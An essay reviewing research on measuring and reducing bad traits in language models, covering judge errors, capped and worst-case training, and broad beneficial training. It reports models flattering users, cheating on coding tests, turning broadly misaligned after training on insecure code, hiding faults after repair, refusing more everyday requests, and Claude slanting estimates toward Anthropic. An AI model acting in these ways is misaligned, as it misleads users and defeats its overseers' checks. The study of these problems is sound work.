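The vocabulary that prompts are drawn from can reverse a ranking. With prompts from each model's own vocabulary, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano ran past 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time and Mistral 7B only 1.9%. When both received prompts from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model, Nemotron's rate fell to 0.9% and Mistral's rose to 9.0%. The second comparison is fairer because both models got the same kind of prompt, but it doesn't show which one would run on more often with real users.

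### The worst score is partly bad luck

When a tester measures many traits, the one with the highest observed failure rate usually looks worse than it is, even with representative prompts and a perfect judge. Suppose a model has 50 traits that each fail 2% of the time, and the tester tries each on 200 prompts. The average trait will fail four times, but by chance the worst of the 50 will fail about nine times on average, an observed rate of 4.5%. A report that named this trait as the model's worst habit would be wrong, because it is no worse than the other 49.

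More thorough testing makes the problem worse. With only ten such traits, the worst observed rate would be about 3.6%. If the tester checks each of the 50 traits in 20 kinds of conversation, to find habits that appear only in some of them, and uses 200 prompts for each combination, the worst of the 1,000 observed rates will be about 5.9%. A developer who tests more traits will therefore tend to report a higher worst rate for the same model. Comparing that rate with one from a developer who tested fewer traits would be unfair and would discourage thorough testing.

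The remedy is to test the apparent worst trait again on new prompts. The new results aren't biased upward, because the tester chose the trait before seeing them. In the example, a retest with 2,000 new prompts would give about 2% on average, and nearly always between 1.4% and 2.6%, which is precise enough to show that the original 4.5% was a fluke.

Retesting only one trait, however, can miss a real problem. Suppose 49 traits fail 2% of the time and one fails 5% of the time. If each is tested on 200 prompts, the worst trait alone has the highest measured failure rate only about 54% of the time. Otherwise, at least one of the other 49 matches or exceeds it by chance. If the tester retests the ten traits with the highest measured failure rates, the worst trait will be among them about 90% of the time. A sensible design therefore tests many traits on modest samples, then retests the ones that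 did badly on much larger samples.

The same applies when a tester calculates a measure of the worst outcomes, such as CVaR, for many traits and reports the highest value. It also applies when a company tests 30 models and rejects the one with the worst score. That score probably reflects bad luck as well as real faults in the model.

### Who decides how bad a failure is

A rare habit can be worse than a frequent one. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4, the model reinforced delusional or paranoid beliefs in only 5 of every 100,000 replies and fabricated facts about 62 times as often. If reinforcing a delusion does more than 62 times as much harm as inventing a fact, then reinforcing delusions is the worse habit overall. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it does, and testing couldn't settle the disagreement.

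The usual way to combine frequency and harm comes from finance. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) multiply the probability of each response by the loss assigned to it, then add up the results to get the expected loss. They also warn that a limited sample may contain no tail events. An unseen failure then has an estimated probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the expected loss, however severe it is.

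Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, separate failures that a company can price, such as a mistaken refund, from those that have no agreed price and that people can only rank, such as a severe clinical error. Failures of the first kind count against the system's value. For the second kind, the deployer sets a maximum probability and rejects any system that exceeds it, whatever its other merits. The limits differ between deployments, so a model can be unacceptable for a hospital but acceptable as a research assistant.

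A deployer may be unable to check whether a model meets such a limit. By the 3/n rule, checking a limit of one severe error in 100,000 answers takes about 300,000 trials on realistic questions without a single severe error. Few hospitals could run that many trials, let alone have doctors check the answers.

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (July 2026), Schneier and Raghavan proposed scoring AI agents on their worst behaviour rather than their best. They worry about agents that do what someone literally asked in a way no reasonable person would want, such as booking a seat on a full flight by breaking into the airline's database. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and check that the agent does the job, since one that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score. They haven't built the benchmark, and they don't specify who would set the weights.

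Developers are poorly placed to set severity weights alone. They know how often a model fails, but deployers know more about how much a failure would harm them, and some of those harmed are neither developers nor deployers, like the BBC in the case of Apple's news summaries. If a developer publishes separate rates for each behaviour, a bank and a novelist can apply their own weights. If it publishes only a single severity-weighted score, it has chosen the weights for both. Abbas and colleagues similarly suggest that when costs are converted into value, results should be reported for a range of conversion rates, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the rate chosen.

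### When the judge is wrong

Every method here relies on a judge to decide which replies are bad, and even a fairly accurate judge can be badly wrong about rare habits. Suppose a habit appears in 0.3% of replies, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but also wrongly flags 1% of the good replies. It will flag about 1.27% of all replies, more than four times the true rate, and nearly 80% of those flags will be wrong.

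A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. If the judge catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, then

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction is very sensitive to f when the habit is rare. In the example, a tester who believed f was 1.2% instead of 1% would estimate a true rate of less than 0.1%. To measure a habit that appears in 5 of every 100,000 replies, the tester needs to know f to within a few cases per 100,000.

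The judge's errors can distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. In the earlier example, each sycophantic reply had a weight of 1/500. Ordinary replies have a weight of about 2, because the altered version writes them half as often as the original. If the judge wrongly flags just one of them, it adds 2/200, or 1 percentage point, to an estimate that should be 0.1%.

Tests of judges are usually too small to measure such error rates. Gupta and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.1 with human graders on 40 transcripts and found a correlation of 0.86. The model and the graders ranked the transcripts similarly, but 40 transcripts are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The team had also refined its prompts while watching how Claude models failed as judges, which may have helped Opus do well.

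Judges also disagree about what the rules mean. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether replies followed OpenAI's published rules for its models. Their verdicts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements came from different readings of the same rule, so a better judge wouldn't necessarily resolve them.

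A successful forecast doesn't show that the grader is accurate either. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all fabricated facts would do so both times. The forecast could match the later measurement exactly even though both were half the true rate.

People who check a judge by reading some of its decisions need to include replies it passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 0.3% of replies, all correctly, and people then read 300 of the replies it passed and find nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, the habit could still be present in up to 1% of the replies it passed, which would be more than three times as many cases as it caught.

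## Should training aim at the worst trait or at the average?

Training that maximises average reward will leave a bad habit in place whenever removing it would lose more reward elsewhere than it gains. Developers can instead set a limit on the habit, or focus training on the model's worst trait or its worst replies. Experiments with all three methods have improved the worst results, often with little loss in the average, but mostly with small models and faults that are easy to score. Limits look like the best choice for a habit that a developer can already measure. For habits that nobody has listed, the most promising results come from training good behaviour broadly.

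### Four goals for a model that flatters

Let r be the reward for a reply, E the average over all replies, and cⱼ a score for how strongly a reply shows bad trait j. A developer could choose any of these goals:

- **Mean:** maximise E[r].
- **Mean with caps:** maximise E[r] while keeping E[cⱼ] at or below a limit τⱼ for each bad trait.
- **Max-min:** score each trait separately and maximise the lowest average score.
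- **CVaR:** maximise the average reward of the worst share α of replies, such as the worst 5%.

In practice, each goal usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its replies, and a flattering reply scores 2 points less than an ordinary one. Training can make flattery rarer, but doing so makes every reply slightly less helpful, and removing the last few cases lowers helpfulness the most. The table shows five models that training could produce, with invented numbers. Helpfulness is the score of an ordinary reply, and candour is a separate trait score.

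| Replies that flatter | Helpfulness | Candour | Worst trait | Mean reward | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.00 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 7.80 | 6.00 |
| 5% | 7.95 | 6.5 | 6.50 | 7.85 | 5.95 |
| 2% | 7.85 | 7.5 | 7.50 | 7.81 | 7.05 |
| 1% | 7.65 | 8.0 | 7.65 | 7.63 | 7.25 |
| 0% | 7.35 | 9.0 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 7.35 |

The four goals lead to four different models. Mean reward is highest when 5% of replies flatter. A 3% cap excludes that model, and the best remaining one flatters in 2% of replies. Max-min training stops at 1%, because below that helpfulness becomes the worst trait. CVaR training removes flattery completely. Compared with the highest mean, average reward is 0.04 points lower with the cap, 0.22 lower with max-min and 0.50 lower with CVaR.

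The CVaR column also shows a weakness. Halving flattery from 10% to 5% slightly lowers the score, because the worst 5% of replies are all flattering either way. Training that moves in small steps might therefore never reach the better models further down. Real flattery varies in severity, so training could still make the worst cases milder, but reducing how often a habit occurs doesn't improve a 5% CVaR score until the habit appears in fewer than 5% of replies.

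All this assumes that flattery lowers the reward. If the reward comes from users who prefer flattering replies, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, those replies won't be among the worst 5%. Training on either the mean or CVaR will then encourage flattery. Caps and max-min training avoid this problem as long as the developer scores flattery separately from user ratings.

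### How a cap works

To enforce a cap, the training program subtracts a penalty, λ × (c − τ), from the reward, where c is the measured level of the bad trait and τ is the cap. It raises the weight λ while the model exceeds the cap and lowers it once the model is within the cap. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports λ rising and falling this way for a model with a cap on harmfulness. With several bad traits, each can have its own weight, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

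In the flattery example, the cap has the same effect as raising the penalty for a flattering reply from 2 points to any value between 3.3 and 20. A developer could set such a penalty by hand, but would have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

Most caps apply to an average. For example, *LACONIC* (2026) caps the average length of a model's answers, so hard questions can still get long answers if easy ones get short ones. This flexibility is useful for length, but an average cap on a habit is risky because the habit can be rare overall and still common in one subject. Claude's sycophancy about relationships would stay under a cap of 1% of all conversations, although it affected a quarter of the conversations on that subject. A developer who knows where a habit appears can set a separate cap there.

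Averages can also hide severe cases. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then caps average harm. Many harmless replies can therefore make up for a few terrible ones. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues instead rank a model's replies by harm and compare each rank with the same rank from the model before this training. Their method can give extra weight to the most harmful ranks.

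Training with all the weight on the worst ranks, as in CVaR, made 97% of replies safe, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF, so unsafe replies fell by more than half. But the model won fewer helpfulness comparisons and reduced average harm by nearly a tenth less than Safe RLHF did. A weighting that rises steeply towards the worst ranks but still counts the rest produced 96% safe replies and a model about as helpful as Safe RLHF's. Most of the safety gain was therefore possible without ignoring the average.

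These results come from a model with 3 billion parameters, and the same scoring model guided the training and evaluated the results. On harmful requests from another benchmark, an independent judge preferred the CVaR version's reply 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That difference is too small to mean much, given how much the results varied across three training runs.

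### Training on whatever is worst

*Projection Optimization* (2025) describes max-min training as suited to someone who wants a model with "no obvious drawback" on any objective. Max-min training uses the strict minimum, which lies at one end of the family of generalised means.

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested max-min training, which aims to raise the worst score, on reasoning tasks rather than personality traits. It built on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Under strict max-min training, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst at the time, so after the early steps the model got almost no training on a number puzzle called Countdown. The team fixed this by also considering how fast each task was improving, with a setting that controls how much the worst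 score counts.

With nine tasks, the setting that most favoured the worst task raised that task's accuracy by 16 percentage points over GRPO and by 6 over DAPO, a stronger variant, but average accuracy fell. With only three tasks, both the worst and the average improved, because the other methods kept training the model on Countdown after it was already good at it. Training on the worst task can therefore help without lowering the average if ordinary training spends too much effort on tasks the model already does well.

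A developer can also blend the two goals. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimises

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst loss

where χ is between 0 and 1. If we apply the same blend to the flattery example, giving the worst trait a tenth of the weight is enough to move from the 5% model to the 2% one. The 2% model then remains the best choice until the worst trait has slightly more than half the weight. A small amount of concern for the worst trait gets most of the benefit here, though with other numbers it might not.

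Personality traits would be harder to train this way than puzzles. Ramesh and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program can check, and they leave open whether the method works without such checks. The trait that looks worst in a small sample also often looks that way by chance, so strict max-min training would often target noise.

Rare habits also create a problem for GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers get the same reward. If the reward depended only on flattery, and 1% of replies were flattering, 92% of groups of eight replies would contain no flattery, and the model would learn nothing from them.

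### Learning from one reply in twenty

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR directly. The method generates a batch of replies, scores them, and updates the model on the whole batch at first, then on a gradually shrinking share with the lowest scores. The share shrinks gradually because a model that trains only on failures from the start has little chance to learn what a good reply looks like.

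Researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. But the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary reviews, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 44.3 to 47.4.

One of their examples shows why the choice of reward matters. A review began by calling a television film horrendous, cheap and boring, and the risk-averse model continued it with praise for the casting and acting. The result scored well for sentiment but no longer made sense as a review. Focusing on the worst replies makes a flawed reward more damaging, because a negative tone is often appropriate in those replies.

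With a 5% CVaR goal and a batch of 200 replies, only the 10 worst guide the final stage of training, although the developer must generate and score all 200. Learning from 200 replies would require generating 4,000. With only 10 replies to learn from, the estimates that guide training would be about 4.5 times as noisy, because using a twentieth of the replies raises noise by the square root of 20. Most batches of 200 would also contain no example of a very rare failure. To train against one, a developer would need prompts that provoke it, or a version of the model altered to fail more often.

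Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a smoother method in which a second network learns a threshold, η, for each prompt. A reply with reward G then gets a credit of

η − max(η − G, 0) / α

With α at 0.05 and a threshold of 6, replies with rewards of 7 and 10 both get a credit of 6, while a reply with a reward of 4 gets −34. Training therefore strongly discourages bad replies but does nothing to turn an adequate reply into an excellent one. This would be a poor goal for a model that searches for proofs, because only its best attempt counts.

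Training on the worst replies did little measured harm to the average. On film reviews, a model trained on its worst 10% of replies scored 0.66 on its worst 20% and 0.79 on its worst 80%. A model trained on its worst 90% scored 0.29 and 0.89. The narrower focus raised the first score by 0.37 and lowered the second by 0.10, but scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the loss could be chance. On a test of harmful replies, the model trained on the worst replies did better on both measures. But neither measure includes the best 20% of replies, where the loss should be greatest according to the formula. These models had 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

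The two CVaR methods also treat a repeated habit differently. Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst replies from the whole batch, so if a model flatters everyone who asks about a relationship, training concentrates on those conversations. Liu and colleagues take the worst replies to each prompt. If every reply to a prompt is equally flattering, the worst 5% are no worse than the rest, so training gives that prompt no extra weight. The first approach is better for correcting a habit tied to one subject, and the second for occasional lapses that could happen anywhere.

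### Four ways to remove one trait

A developer who wants to remove a single trait can change the reward, filter the training data, steer the model's internal activity or add an instruction.

Changing the reward works best when the developer knows which signal caused the habit, as OpenAI did with the goblins. But an unwanted trait may also be useful. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that rewarding shorter answers made Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less accurate. Adjusting the balance between brevity and accuracy during training gave only limited gains. Users who find a model long-winded might not want shorter answers if they knew those answers would be less accurate.

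Filtering the data removes examples of the trait before the model can learn from them. But a model can also learn a trait from examples that look harmless, as Owain Evans, director of the research organisation TruthfulAI, explained in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team trained a model on 90 facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. A filter that checked one fact at a time would have passed them all, because each was harmless. Together, though, the facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views.

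In another experiment, a model taught to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a quirk could pass between them through text that looks unrelated to it. But the researchers designed these cases to defeat filters, and a distinctive word is much easier to filter out.

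Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Angell and colleagues used it to make sycophancy more common, but a developer would use it to push the model away from the trait. Evans describes the result as a kind of dial, which researchers can also use to monitor the trait. Steering may be too imprecise for sycophancy, since a model pushed away from agreement might disagree with users who are right.

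Adding an instruction is the easiest method to apply and to undo, but it can have surprising effects on accuracy. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) told models to take on particular personality traits and then tested them. Models told to be extremely careless and irresponsible scored 20 to 40 percentage points lower on safety tests and did much worse on general knowledge. Less predictably, models told to be very extraverted lost 4.6 to 9.4 points on a test of truthfulness, with little change in general knowledge. A company that tells its assistant to be more outgoing could therefore make it less truthful without noticing.

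These instructions were extreme, and milder ones should do less damage. When the team asked GPT-4.1 to be neutral on all five personality traits in the study, its truthfulness score rose by 3.9 points. The team also cites evidence that models follow an instruction less closely as a conversation goes on, so an instruction that works in a short test may fail in a long chat.

### Side effects of changing a character

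In *Giving LLMs a personality is just good engineering*, Goedecke argues that changing one part of a model's personality is hard because post-training picks out a whole character from the vast range in the original training text. A developer can choose which direction to push the model, but can't fully control what else changes.

The most direct test of this idea is *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous draft from 2026. It uses eleven versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, each trained to have a different character, such as loving, sarcastic, sycophantic or misaligned. All the versions answered moral dilemmas, and models judged which of two answers better fitted each character. The resulting grid shows how training for one trait changed the other ten.

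A 400-point difference in scores represents a tenfold difference in the judges' overall trust. Training raised the intended trait by 156 points on average, to about 2.5 times the original model's level. The largest gain was 241 points, for sycophancy. Goodness gained only 15, probably because the original model already had a lot of it. Training for any other trait, even being loving, lowered goodness.

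The most surprising result was for sarcasm. The sarcastic model gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model deliberately trained to be misaligned. When researchers instead instructed the original model to be sarcastic, the link between sarcasm and misalignment didn't appear, because the judges saw its replies as an obvious performance.

This is good evidence that traits are connected, but the experiment added characters rather than removing faults, so we can't infer that removing sarcasm would make a model safer. The scoring method also gives more weight to judges that show the trait themselves, and a misaligned model may be a poor judge of misalignment.

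These links support the objection that fixing one fault at a time only brings out others. The accuracy-first prompt also removed most of Gemini's sycophancy but made it cold. Similarly, when Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on one family of puzzles after another, it tended to forget the earlier ones. Training on all the families together gave 46.3% accuracy on the worst task, compared with 41.1% for the best sequence.

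A developer can limit all the known faults at once and recheck every trait after each change. This should prevent most cases where training replaces one known fault with another. It doesn't protect against unknown faults, which is the main reason to consider broader training.

### Training good behaviour broadly

In 2026, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested a broader approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations that test fifteen good traits, including truthfulness, fairness and planning for things to go wrong. The conversations covered twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each conversation came with criteria for a good reply. The team replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations, then compared that model with one given the same amount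 of training on the usual data alone.

The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the team used only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, so the team didn't need to identify cheating on code as the model's worst habit in order to reduce it.

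The criteria seem to have caused the improvement. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten evaluations it checked improved significantly. The model doesn't seem to have sacrificed ability for these gains, since it matched or beat its counterpart on tests of science, mathematics and coding.

The new model also resisted harmful instructions better. When told to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved by similar amounts when told to be a careful adviser, so the new model hadn't become harder to instruct in general.

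Better behaviour on average doesn't guarantee that any particular fault improves. Results got significantly worse on three of the 53 evaluations, and one of those losses could matter more to a given deployer than all 44 gains. The team's analysis of earlier OpenAI models suggests why this can happen. Scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated (about 0.11 on average). A single common factor explained 28% of the variation between them, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Broad training can therefore improve the shared component of good behaviour, but most of the variation is specific to particular tests.

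Nobody seems to have compared broad training directly with training against a model's worst trait. To do so, researchers could give two copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one on broad good behaviour and the other against its worst known fault. They would then measure that fault, average quality, and faults that neither copy was trained against. I expect the targeted copy would do better on the known fault and the broad copy would do better on the unfamiliar ones. If so, a developer should use broad training first and then limit any serious faults that remain.

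### When one narrow fault spreads

Training can also spread bad behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. Evans's team trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then deceived users, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised Nazis.

Evans doesn't claim to have a full explanation, but the leading idea is that training changes the character the model is playing. Characters who secretly sabotage code but are otherwise kind and honest would be very unusual in the original training text. Generally malicious characters are more common, so they may be easier for the model to learn. When OpenAI repeated the work, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

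This is a good reason to keep even narrow faults out of training data and rewards, since one fault can do far more damage than its share of the examples suggests. It is a weaker reason to train against a finished model's worst habit. The misbehaviour spread because researchers trained the fault into the model, and a habit that is already there won't necessarily spread if the developer leaves it alone.

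If many faults come from a shared character, improving that character should reduce several of them at once, which favours broad training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had already been trained on beneficial traits lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, while a comparison model lost 0.36. Both became almost equally bad at one of the medical tests. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

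Evans expects good behaviour learned in narrow training to spread too, but told Qureshi this would be less useful in practice. Almost any bad character counts as misaligned, while developers want a very specific kind of good behaviour and need it to be extremely reliable.

Attempts to repair such a model can also hide the fault. Evans's team tried mixing in good data, retraining the model on good behaviour, and giving it an innocent explanation for the bad examples. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but often misbehaved when a question resembled the original training. In one case, the training data mixed normal recipes with seafood recipes that included something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when asked about making money in the maritime industry.

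A developer that trains against a fault and then checks only average quality could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fault is gone. The retest needs to include the kinds of conversation where the fault first appeared, with new wording so that the model can't pass by learning the old test.

### Blandness, disagreement and hidden faults

Removing every trait that anyone dislikes would probably make a model bland. Suppose a model has twenty harmless quirks, each of which 5% of users dislike and 30% enjoy. A developer that removes any trait that at least 5% of users dislike would remove all twenty. If the developer removes only traits that would make people stop using the model, all twenty might stay.

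Training for safer behaviour seems to make models somewhat more cautious. In the study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only questions that both models answered. But ordinary users get 12 more refusals in every 1,000 conversations, and some of these are probably unnecessary.

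There is less evidence that such training makes writing duller. Chaudhary and colleagues found that their models' wording was almost equally varied after ordinary and risk-averse training. But they measured variety by counting distinct words and phrases, which can't show whether a model has lost its sense of humour or a distinctive style.

Goedecke disagrees with critics who would welcome a model with no personality, arguing that a useful model needs some human-like character because it learned from text written by and about people. But Goedecke accepts that some models, such as Kimi-K2, are much more matter-of-fact than others, so a developer can still choose how much personality to include.

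Users also disagree about which traits are faults. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a single reward model trained on people with different preferences learns a weighted blend of them, which can serve some groups badly. Suppose 80% of users want a bluntness of 2 out of 10, the rest want 8, and each person's satisfaction is 10 minus the distance from their ideal. Average satisfaction is highest, at 8.8, when bluntness is 2, but the minority then gets only 4. Max-min training across the two groups would set bluntness to 5, which gives everyone 7. Letting people choose their own setting would give everyone 10.

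Liu and colleagues built a model that lets a deployer choose how much weight to give the worst replies each time it uses the model. The results nearly match those of separate models trained for each level. This helps when a hospital and a novelist want different amounts of caution. If they disagree about which behaviour is bad, they would need separate caps or separate personalities, because the same reward defines a bad reply for both.

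Finally, a visible quirk may be easier to tolerate than a hidden one. Evans's team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not when the user mentioned OpenAI or Google. An investor can ignore a goblin in a metaphor, but can't correct for a bias that appears only as a slightly lower number. A developer with time to fix only one of these habits should fix the biased estimates, even if the goblins draw more complaints.
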